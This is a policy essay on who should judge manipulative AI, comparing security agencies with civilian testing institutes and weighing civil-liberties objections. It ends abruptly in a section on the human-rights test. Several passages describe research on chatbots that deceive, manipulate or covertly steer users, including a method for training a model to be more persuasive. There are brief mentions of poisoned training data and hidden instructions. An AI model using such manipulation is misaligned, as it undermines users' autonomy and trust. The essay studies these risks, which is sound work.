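# Security agencies as judges of manipulative AI, and their conflicts of interest

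## Who judges manipulative AI, and what they judge

Governments test advanced AI systems for the harm they could do. Most of this testing deals with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, but some examines how far a chatbot can change what its users believe or do, and by what means. The testers often work in intelligence and security bodies, or in civilian institutes close to them, and people disagree about whether this is a good arrangement.

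Much of the disagreement is over the words "persuasion" and "manipulation". Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, including honest argument. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. People disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation, and this causes more trouble here than it would in most kinds of testing. A tester can see whether a model has broken into a computer network, but whether a model manipulates people depends partly on what the tester has decided to call manipulation.

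Suppose a chatbot talks to a million voters before a referendum on joining a military alliance, and many of them change their minds. The chatbot told no lies, but it was warm and patient, and it chose facts that favoured one side. If an official body classes those conversations as manipulation, the developer has a dangerous product and will probably retrain the model to argue that side less well. If the body classes them as persuasion, nothing happens. So whoever decides what counts as manipulation also decides which AI systems the government treats as threats and, indirectly, which messages it treats that way, without having to ban any of them.

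It also matters who decides. A defence ministry would have a stake in that referendum, while a university psychology department mostly wouldn't. A judge has a conflict of interest when its other duties or stakes could bias its judgement, whether or not they do.

### Four powers

"Judging" manipulative AI covers four separate powers: defining manipulation, measuring it, setting a threshold, and acting on the result. One body can hold all four, or a government can divide them among several.

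Defining manipulative AI is mostly a matter of writing criteria, for example that appeals to fear count as manipulation, that a chatbot is manipulative if it hides a commercial sponsor, or that emotional warmth alone is acceptable.

In the laboratory, researchers measure a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques, separately from its efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to it. A model might constantly flatter and frighten its users without influencing anyone, or it might influence many people with plain, accurate facts. A propensity score depends heavily on how manipulation is defined, because someone has to label each technique as manipulative or not. An efficacy score depends much less on that definition, so it can't show whether the influence was manipulative.

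Judging a model dangerous requires a threshold for how far it may shift users' opinions. An experiment might show that a model moves the average user five points on a hundred-point opinion scale. Whether that makes the model dangerous depends on how much influence a society will tolerate, and on which subjects, so no experiment can settle it. If the model is judged dangerous, the response can range from speaking privately with the developer to issuing a public warning, delaying the release or banning the model.

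Bias in measurement is easiest to catch, at least where testers publish their methods, because outsiders can run the same test and compare results. Bias in a definition or threshold is much harder to catch because there is no right answer to compare it with. A body with no legal powers can still have great influence if ministers and companies act on its findings.

### Three kinds of body

A security agency is an intelligence, military or internal-security body. The two that come up most are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, which intercept communications and help defend their governments' networks.

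A security-focused institute is a civilian government body that tests AI for national-security risks and works with security agencies but is not one itself. Examples are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre now known as CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body.

A counter-disinformation unit is a government team that monitors public communication for false or manipulated content and may respond to it or flag it to platforms. It examines what people post, whereas AISI and CAISSI study what AI models can do. In Britain, several teams have shared this work. According to RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, by Sophie Williams-Dunning, Andy Pryce and Jamie MacColl, three departments do most of the detecting and countering of information threats: the Home Office for domestic threats,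 the Foreign Office for overseas ones, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

DSIT also housed AISI, so for some years one department held both an AI-testing institute and a counter-disinformation team. That ended in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke DSIT up. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for online safety and for mis- and disinformation goes to the culture department, and AISI goes to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Ministers' stated reasons are about media policy and economic growth, and they don't seem to have made the change for the sake of AISI's independence. But it does separate the people who test chatbots from those who monitor social media.

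The distinction between counter-disinformation units and security agencies could become less clear, however. Williams-Dunning, Pryce and MacColl want a new body to detect, assess and respond to information threats. It would draw on investigatory powers law and share intelligence with the intelligence agencies, so it would have features of both.

These distinctions matter because evidence about one kind of body is often a poor guide to another. If a counter-disinformation unit flags lawful posts to a platform, that is a reason to worry about officials who handle other people's speech under time pressure, but it is weak evidence about a laboratory that pays volunteers to argue with a chatbot. Likewise, a careful experiment at AISI is no reason to trust GCHQ with the same question.

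### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its *About* page lists £66 million of funding a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their release. The move to the Cabinet Office brings it nearer to the prime minister, who has also set up an AI taskforce next door. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, calls the whole break-up of DSIT a mistake, partly because the AI minister's responsibilities are now split between two departments. AISI remains a civilian body rather than an intelligence one, and it still reports to ministers and has gained no independence from the government of the day.

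The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office.

The government's statements about renaming AISI did not forbid it from working on bias or free speech, though people often remember the renaming as a promise to avoid both. In a letter to a select committee on 24 February, published online by the UK Parliament (2025), Kyle wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament on the same day used softer wording, that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts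 as bias". It also described security as what the team had always worked on, which would mean that nothing had changed. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told reporters that the announcement left him "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The disclaimer is slightly at odds with one of the AI Security Institute's own research programmes, called "human influence". The institute's *Our Research Agenda* warns that as people hand more decisions to AI systems, those systems may become able to manipulate them openly or steer them subtly, and that at scale this could destabilise a society. The team mainly runs laboratory studies with human volunteers, on three risks. The first is overt persuasion, deception and manipulation, which the agenda describes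 together as deliberate attempts to reduce people's "autonomy of thought or action". The second is the one-sided emotional bond that some users form with a chatbot, which leaves them open to pressure. The third is influence that people don't notice, exerted "for commercial or political ends".

The word "political" is awkward for AISI. A researcher can measure how far a chatbot shifts opinion on immigration without holding any view about what people should be free to say. But to call the shift manipulation, the researcher needs a view about which political influence is legitimate, and that is at least close to the questions that Kyle said AISI would leave to others. The agenda's account of overt influence puts persuasion in the same category as deception, which makes the judgment harder.

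In one study, AISI's researchers built a social game in which a detective chats with a target and tries to work out the target's gender. The target is told to either be honest or deceive. People and a deliberately humanlike chatbot take turns in both roles, so the researchers can compare how well each lies, spots lies and steers the other player. They want to know which deceptive strategies AI systems use and whether some groups of people fall for them more than others. The team also surveyed over a thousand people about humanlike chatbots, and most British respondents thought AI should say that it isn't human and should not express emotions.

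AISI's publicly named partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ; the Laboratory for AI Security Research; the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory; and "the national security community". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the defence laboratory in particular, as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI.

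The detail of the agenda is more reassuring than the list. The cyber centre appears in the descriptions of the work on cyberattacks and model safeguards, and national-security and police partners help with the work on crime. The description of the human influence programme doesn't mention any security partner designing its studies, though it includes "government partners" among those who receive the results. The agenda as a whole lists national-security partners among the main audiences for AISI's findings. So the published record shows security bodies only as an audience for the persuasion research. That record is incomplete, since AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and aims.

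The closest tie was the appointment of Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as AISI's interim director in autumn 2025. He replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott. Transformer, which broke the news in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, expected the appointment to strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont's official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, describes him as a senior national-security leader who had worked both on the threats from AI and on speeding up its adoption across the national-security community.

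Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who helped set up AISI, took over from Beaumont as director in August 2026, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), from the end of November, names two "Directors" as its senders, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. But Burnikell's title is chief strategy officer, so de Zoete appears to be in charge.

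For most of a year, someone who came from GCHQ and later returned to it ran the institute that tests how well AI persuades people. An official who may go back to an agency has some reason to stay on good terms with it, which is enough to create a conflict of interest. That conflict is not evidence that any study's findings changed as a result.

AISI has few of the other powers. Its agenda sets no level of persuasiveness at which a model becomes unacceptable. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In the terms used above, AISI defines and measures, then reports its findings to others.

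### The American centre and Executive Order 14409

The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST (NIST, 2025). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Lutnick explained the change by complaining that national security had long served as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. Civil-liberties critics make a similar complaint about security bodies, but Lutnick made it while in charge of one.

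On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order very probably prompted the new name, though the department's announcement doesn't mention the centre.

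NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security. Its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; persuasion is not among them. Under a separate part of its remit, CAISSI is to assess "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems. It also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on how to run evaluations.

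If a Chinese model and an American one nudged their users towards their makers' politics with equal skill, the influence part of CAISSI's remit would cover only the Chinese model. There may be decent reasons for that, since a hostile state could use a popular chatbot to push its line. But the remit's definition reflects a choice about whose influence counts as a threat, and that choice isn't based on any laboratory result.

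The most important American development is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 of the order gives a security agency a formal role.

The Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They had to consult several other officials, including the head of NIST. The process must also set the capability threshold at which the government labels a model a "covered frontier model".

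The order says the NSA director makes "such a determination", which most naturally means setting the threshold. It is vaguer about who then applies the threshold to a particular model, and refers only to "the Federal Government". Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others from the defence department. That list does not include NIST, where the civilian testers are based.

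The same officials also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government may therefore see the model well before any public release. The company and the government choose those partners together. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the final text, Section 3 also cannot be read as authorising any compulsory licence or clearance.

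All of this concerns cyber capability, and the order does not mention persuasion or manipulation. The order shows how a security agency can become the judge of AI models, but it is not an example of a security agency judging manipulation.

The order is still a useful template because it clearly separates the four powers. The president chose the subject, three agencies build the test, and the head of the NSA sets the threshold. The order gives almost no formal power to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, notes that developers can decline to take part, the criteria can be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short. It adds that the order never defines a covered frontier model, so the definition depends on where the officials set the threshold. If a later president replaced "cyber" with "persuasive"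 in the order, the process could stay much the same, and the NSA director would decide how persuasive a chatbot could be before the government took an interest.

The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it sounds. According to the same explainer, the administration has required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that knows this may not feel entirely free to refuse a request from the NSA. The government is also a customer as well as a judge. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that tells the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA therefore helps decide which models are dangerous while its own community is trying to obtain them.

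### Who tests persuasion now

Of the government bodies described here, only the AI Security Institute (AISI) has a public programme of persuasion testing, and the programme is active. In October 2026 its homepage featured a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. That June, its human influence team released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, in five languages and in text and speech. In October the team was still advertising for an engineering lead.

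AI developers and university researchers run persuasion experiments, as AISI does. CAISSI's remit covers influence only when it comes from an adversary's system, and the NSA's benchmark under the June order is for cyber skills. Security agencies may test persuasion in secret, and outsiders would have no easy way of knowing. The best-documented government testing of AI persuasion comes from AISI, a civilian institute with security partners that can neither demand a model nor stop its release.

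## The case for security agencies as judges

Most people who want security agencies to judge AI models are thinking about hacking rather than persuasion. Their arguments are still worth applying to persuasion, because some of them are good and because a government that has built one testing scheme around the NSA may well use the same design for its next one.

The argument for security agencies as judges is that they seem to meet all the requirements at once. If a hostile state tunes a chatbot to turn voters against a military alliance, the intelligence officers who intercept that state's messages know the most about its methods. Developers will show an unreleased model to the government sooner than to a university. The test results might help other attackers, so someone has to keep them secure. The testers also shouldn't depend on AI companies for their salaries, and somebody has to act if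 they find something bad.

Each of these needs could justify letting the agency decide, or only letting it advise whoever decides. A court, for example, hears fingerprint evidence from a police laboratory but reaches the verdict itself.

### What the agencies know

Doppelganger was a Russian influence operation that copied the websites of real newspapers and filled the copies with fake articles. In September 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it was seizing 32 of the operation's internet domains. It alleged that three Russian companies had used the domains under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration, particularly Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy chief of staff. According to JURIST's *US Justice Department announces measures targeting Russian disinformation* (2024), Attorney General Merrick Garland cited an internal Kremlin planning document whose goals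 included securing the election result that Russia wanted.

The Justice Department is not a spy agency, but defenders of the agencies have this kind of evidence in mind. Outsiders rarely get hold of a foreign government's planning documents.

Researchers and journalists had found a great deal without them, though. Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, at the non-profit EU DisinfoLab, exposed the operation in September 2022, two years before the seizures, and named it Doppelgänger. They traced it to Russia and found that it had cloned at least 17 media outlets, including Bild and The Guardian. Their partner Qurium, a Swedish digital-forensics group, examined the technical side, and its *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger* lists more than 50 domains. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) describes how journalists had, by July 2024, traced the whole path from a reader's click to the fake page,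 which ran partly through German and other European companies. The American government mainly added evidence of who had given the orders and what they wanted, along with the power to seize the domains.

That knowledge is valuable, but it is about the people behind a campaign. If the Kremlin had used a chatbot instead of fake newspapers, the planning document would have shown what the Kremlin intended, but not whether or how the chatbot changed anyone's mind.

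A security agency's knowledge of hostile states is most useful for deciding what to test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it already works this way on cyberattacks. Its staff and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) identify attacks that AI could make possible. The institute then works out which skills a model would need for them and tests for those skills with more than 80 automated evaluations. The same division of labour would suit influence operations. An agency would describe how a hostile campaign works, and civilian testers would find out whether a model could run it.

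Agencies can also publish some of what they know. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies that were copying American models by distillation (training one model on another's answers).

*How do AI models persuade?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports "little evidence" so far that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. Security agencies may know of unpublicized cases, so secret knowledge might matter more than the public record suggests. But they could share those cases with AISI, which has staff with security clearance. An agency would need to be the judge only if it couldn't share its evidence even with those staff, and then it couldn't explain its judgment to the developer or the public either.

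### Access to the models

In May 2026 the Trump administration was arguing over whether the intelligence agencies or the Commerce Department should evaluate AI models. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it "would be insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). But he also wanted the Commerce Department involved, and his argument that the NSA should have access is much weaker than a claim that it should be the judge.

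On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". His reason had more to do with using the models than with testing them. He said the NSA has used AI for decades but is pushing harder to obtain and deploy the newest systems because they can do so much more. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean several things, from using a company's ordinary service to running security tests on classified networks. Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model.

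The history of Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, suggests that a government doesn't need a spy agency to get this kind of access. The NSA had Mythos, but so did the Commerce Department's civilian testing institute, then called CAISI, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA, which works only on defence, did not. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA's counterparts in Britain said they had access through AISI, the civilian institute there. The access argument would lead us to expect the reverse, with the civilian institute getting access through the spy agencies.

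AISI was also quick. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### Testing persuasion takes people

Early access matters less for testing persuasion than for testing hacking, because the expensive part is finding people to persuade. Gausen reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that nearly 100,000 people have taken part in AISI's human-influence studies. About 77,000 took part in research on persuasion and 16,000 in games of deception. Another 3,500 spent a month talking to chatbots that researchers had adjusted to seek more or less of a relationship with the user.

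Gausen, who works on the team, says it needs so many because influence depends on who the user is, how long the conversation lasts and where it takes place, whereas a coding test involves only the model. An automated test can show that a model produces arguments that look persuasive. To find out whether they persuade anyone, researchers have to assign real people at random to different conversations and compare the results.

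Government backing made the largest of these projects possible. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using both AI and professional fact-checkers.

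Some of the models were free to download, and the commercial ones, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, were already on the market. AISI's co-authors came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. A university with enough money could probably have run the same experiments, so the government mostly contributed scale.

Privileged access could still help. The researchers couldn't retrain many of the commercial models as they had the open ones, because the companies keep them closed. They also found that two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed noticeably in persuasiveness because OpenAI had given them different final training. A tester therefore can't predict how persuasive the next release will be from its size alone, which is a decent reason to test it before the public gets it. AISI's early access seems to cover this work, since its *Research Assistant* job advertisement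 for the human-influence team offers "pre-release access to multiple frontier models".

Early access to commercial models would also leave a large gap, because it wouldn't cover open-weight models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model to be about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model and train it the same way, and the White House has left open-weight models out of its testing scheme.

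Defenders have a better point about expertise. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack top models to find their weaknesses. That is plausible for hacking and code-breaking, but experiments on persuasion need psychologists, survey statisticians and many volunteers. The NSA would probably struggle to recruit 77,000 members of the public to discuss immigration with its chatbot, and those who agreed might not be typical.

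### Results that would help an attacker

Some test results need to stay secret. While a reporter from The New York Times was visiting, AISI's staff got a chatbot to produce a step-by-step recipe for anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot.

The agencies' response to recent work on encryption makes an even better case for them, because a university department probably wouldn't have handled it as well. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause, though it's unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The work stayed secret for months, and then the NSA issued a public warning and guidance for companies.

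Developers also have secrets to protect. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, attaches confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements to the government's access to their models. Security agencies have an advantage in meeting these requirements because guarding secrets is already part of their work.

Research on persuasion seldom produces findings as dangerous to publish as a recipe for anthrax. It might show that chatbots persuade best when they supply plenty of facts, which would be useful to a propagandist but also to a charity, or to a voter who wants to be on guard. AISI and its academic partners published their results in *Science*. They have also described how they made models more persuasive, which AISI evidently didn't think was too dangerous to publish. They trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would shift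 the user's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one.

A few things might deserve more protection, such as the retrained models themselves or a detailed account of which groups are easiest to sway. AISI can protect these too. It already keeps much of its research private, shares it only with certain agencies and companies, and puts its recruits through security checks. The need for secrecy is a reason to give the testers a secure building, and perhaps to have a security agency advise on how to protect it.

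### Who pays the judges

Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". This is probably the most popular argument for government testing, and it's a good one. A developer that finds its chatbot too persuasive loses money by saying so. AISI's researchers earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down far more from AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined.

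But the argument applies to any public body that doesn't depend on the industry's money, and it applies rather poorly to the NSA, which is a customer. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" on AI in national security and gave the defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to rewrite their buying procedures so that new models arrive faster. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that White House officials thought the agencies were adopting AI too slowly while rivals such as China were catching up. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

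An NSA official deciding whether a new model is dangerously persuasive may have colleagues who are waiting to use it. The official might go easy on the model to avoid delaying it or annoying the supplier, or might call it dangerous so that only the agency gets it. There is ample opportunity for bias, though its direction isn't obvious.

Relations with suppliers can also become hostile. The Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on some military uses. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos under special exceptions, according to Defense One. A judge in an ordinary court would have to step aside if their employer were in a lawsuit with the defendant and they were also borrowing the defendant's equipment.

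The memorandum bars national-security bodies from developing or using AI to "censor free speech" or "embed ideological bias". That limits what the agencies do with their own AI, but it doesn't cover a decision that somebody else's chatbot is manipulative, and such a decision could affect speech far more.

### A duty to act

A government that discovers a dangerous chatbot can stop its release, which a university can't do by publishing a paper. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If that is right, the government has gone well beyond the voluntary scheme in the executive order. Defenders of this practice can fairly reply that it shows the government is taking the danger seriously.

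The Doppelganger case suggests a different way to act. The Justice Department seized the domains under money-laundering and trademark law and set out its allegations in a public affidavit. The Treasury imposed sanctions on ten people and two organisations. No intelligence agency had to judge the fake articles, and nobody had to define manipulation, because passing off a website as Der Spiegel can break trademark law whatever its articles contain. Intelligence agencies could supply information for a case like this without deciding it.

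Government action did not end the problem. CORRECTIV noted in July 2024 that earlier sanctions had failed to stop the campaign. After the seizures, the German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger* concluded that American efforts had not deterred the country's adversaries, who were refining their techniques. Outside researchers also continued their work, and EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* (2022) was still receiving updates in 2026.

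Giving the same body the duty to act and the power to set the threshold for acting also creates a problem. People will blame a security agency for missing a hostile campaign, but they may never hear about a harmless chatbot that it held up, so the agency has good reason to set the threshold low. Excessive caution about cyber tools mostly causes delay, but with chatbots that discuss politics it also keeps people from hearing some arguments.

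### The National Cyber Security Centre as a precedent

The defenders' best precedent is Britain's NCSC. It is part of a spy agency, GCHQ, but spends much of its time advising the public and companies on how to choose passwords, install updates and recognise fraudulent emails. Few people seem to refuse the advice because it comes from spies. In June 2026 the NCSC and the other cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly urged swift action on the cyber risks of AI. The NCSC's involvement would strike few people as strange.

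So a body inside a spy agency can become a trusted public adviser. But the reasons this works for cyber security mostly don't apply to speech. An engineer who distrusts GCHQ can check whether a software update closes the hole that the NCSC says it closes. Nearly everyone wants the hole closed, and a company that thinks the advice is wrong can usually ignore it. Even in cyber security, an agency can lose this trust, as the NSA did when its work on encryption standards came under suspicion.

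Suppose the NCSC announced that a popular chatbot was manipulating people before the referendum on the military alliance. People would have only the NCSC's own definition of manipulation to go on, with no security hole to check. Half the country might agree with the chatbot, and the government that GCHQ serves would probably be campaigning on the other side. If the developer retrained the chatbot in response, every user would get the new version, whether or not they believed the NCSC.

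People can take AI influence seriously as a security problem without wanting a security agency to judge it. Matt Freear, an associate fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, argues in *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* that AI could manipulate people on a large scale. His proposed remedies are public education about AI and more open debate about the safeguards that companies build into it.

Some of the NCSC's authority should carry over to questions about influence, however, because some of those questions are technical. They include whether a foreign state tampered with the data that a company used to train its chatbot, whether someone has slipped hidden instructions into the system, and whether a thousand supposedly British accounts all run from one server abroad. The NCSC is well placed to answer these, and other experts could check at least some of its answers. The public could reasonably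 accept a finding from a branch of GCHQ that someone has secretly altered a chatbot, but not a finding that the chatbot argues unfairly.

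## The civil-liberties case against them

Civil-liberties groups have written much more about governments judging social-media posts than about governments testing chatbots, so their case against letting a security agency define manipulation comes mostly from older arguments about disinformation. The case doesn't depend on the agencies being dishonest or the threat being imaginary. *Ministry of Truth*, a campaign page from the British privacy and free-speech group Big Brother Watch, calls disinformation "a real problem" but also a term that governments may exploit.

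Civil-liberties critics argue that because "manipulation" is vague, officials who start by looking for foreign deception end up applying the word to dissent at home. They add that people who think officials may be watching them say less, and that people affected by a secret official finding can't challenge it.

### A vague word

Even "disinformation", which sounds fairly precise, has no agreed definition. In *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, Khan (2021), the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, attributed this to the "intrinsically political and contested nature of the concept". ARTICLE 19 (2021), an international free-speech organisation, told Khan that power-holders had "used and abused" such terms to discredit information they disliked. In Britain, Big Brother Watch's *Submission to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee’s Inquiry* (2024) pointed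 out that every major party has faced accusations of spreading misinformation, usually over complicated policies on which people disagree.

"Manipulation" is harder still. Disinformation at least has to be false, which outsiders can sometimes check, but a manipulative message may be entirely true.

Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews Britain's laws on terrorism and state threats, gives the critics some support. In his July 2026 speech *Online Content or Online Emotion*, he argued that no democratic government has the authority or the ability to remove information for being untrue, except perhaps in a war. He noted that people derided the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory, which the CIA now thinks is the most likely explanation.

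Hall would rather target "emotional manipulation". He suggests a legal duty on platforms to limit it when anonymous accounts do it on a large scale, for example by making those accounts reveal who runs them. But he accepts that anger can be useful, and he calls for "moral and legal and definitional frameworks" to settle when emotional manipulation is acceptable. A campaigner who posts photographs of a bombed hospital wants people to be angry, and so do the people running a Russian bot that reposts them. Until such frameworks exist, a security agency that adopted Hall's term would have to decide for itself which emotional manipulation is acceptable.

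### From foreign deception to domestic dissent

A report to the UN Human Rights Council describes information manipulation around elections as "most frequently home-grown". If so, an agency that looks for manipulation in general will mostly find manipulation by its own country's citizens.

Looking only for foreigners doesn't fully solve this. Hall cites RUSI research finding that the Kremlin increasingly amplifies angry posts by real British users instead of writing its own. The posts it favours include complaints about "two-tier policing", the claim that the police treat some groups more harshly than others. An official tracking the Russian campaign therefore has to read what British people write about the police, and Big Brother Watch says a British counter-disinformation unit did monitor that criticism.

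Ministers deny any interest in dissent. In a February 2024 House of Lords debate, included in Parallel Parliament's *Combating Disinformation* (2024), a minister said the unit looks for "at-scale attempts to manipulate the information environment" and does not go after individuals. Its written policy says it doesn't seek to capture "genuine political debate". Big Brother Watch objects that somebody then has to decide which political debate is genuine. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an attempt to "manipulate".

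The argument resumed in September 2026, when Andy Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" information attacks by hostile states. Hurfurt (2026), arguing Big Brother Watch's side in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, accepted that Russian troll farms are a threat but expected the centre's work to spread to domestic speech. Jankowicz (2026), who led a short-lived American disinformation board in 2022, replied to critics of this kind in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* that they had no evidence of censorship. She had a point, since the centre was only days old, but she also criticised Burnham for not explaining what "disrupt" meant.

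Some other countries define false or manipulative speech broadly. The harms covered by Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act include damage to public confidence in national authorities, according to Global Partners Digital (2023). Khan reports that Egypt prosecuted journalists for "false news" after they wrote about human rights there. These are criminal laws, though, so they are a poor guide to what a British laboratory would do.

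An AI tester doesn't need to read anyone's posts, but it has to choose which subjects its chatbots argue about, so its remit would probably expand by topic. It might start with the Kremlin's case against a military alliance, then add false claims about election fraud, and later add criticism of the police because Russian bots repeat it. Although nobody would have set out to suppress dissent, a model that argued well for the government's critics would then look more dangerous than one that argued equally well for the government.

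### Watched speakers and secret findings

The claim that people speak less when they are watched is plausible, but it has the weakest evidence of the four steps. Khan writes that harsh penalties for false news "can have a chilling effect". She reports that at least 34 journalists went to jail on false-news charges in 2020, compared with one in 2012. These figures cover people whom governments punished, not people who decided to keep quiet, who are much harder to count.

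The claim is weaker still when officials test a chatbot on volunteers, who have agreed to take part. It would be stronger if an agency asked developers for their users' real conversations to see how a model influences people in daily life. Many users would hesitate to discuss politics with a chatbot if GCHQ might read the transcript.

For now, people who deal directly with the government have the most reason to be careful. Some experts interviewed about an American order on bias in AI for Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) would speak only anonymously because they feared retribution. A developer who needs official approval has a similar reason to avoid disputes with the government, particularly over answers to political questions, which bring in little money.

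Secrecy makes all of this harder to correct. If an agency privately tells a developer that its chatbot is manipulative, the developer can argue, but users can't because they never learn of the conversation. Even people who suspect official pressure may be unable to get a court to rule on it. In Murthy v. Missouri, the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that the social-media users and states suing the government hadn't shown a close enough link between officials' pressure and their injuries. Tech Policy Press' *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* adds that courts usually defer to the government over contracts and security clearances, so officials can punish a speaker through decisions that look like ordinary management.

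### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets a test for restrictions on speech. A restriction must have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, sets very similar conditions.

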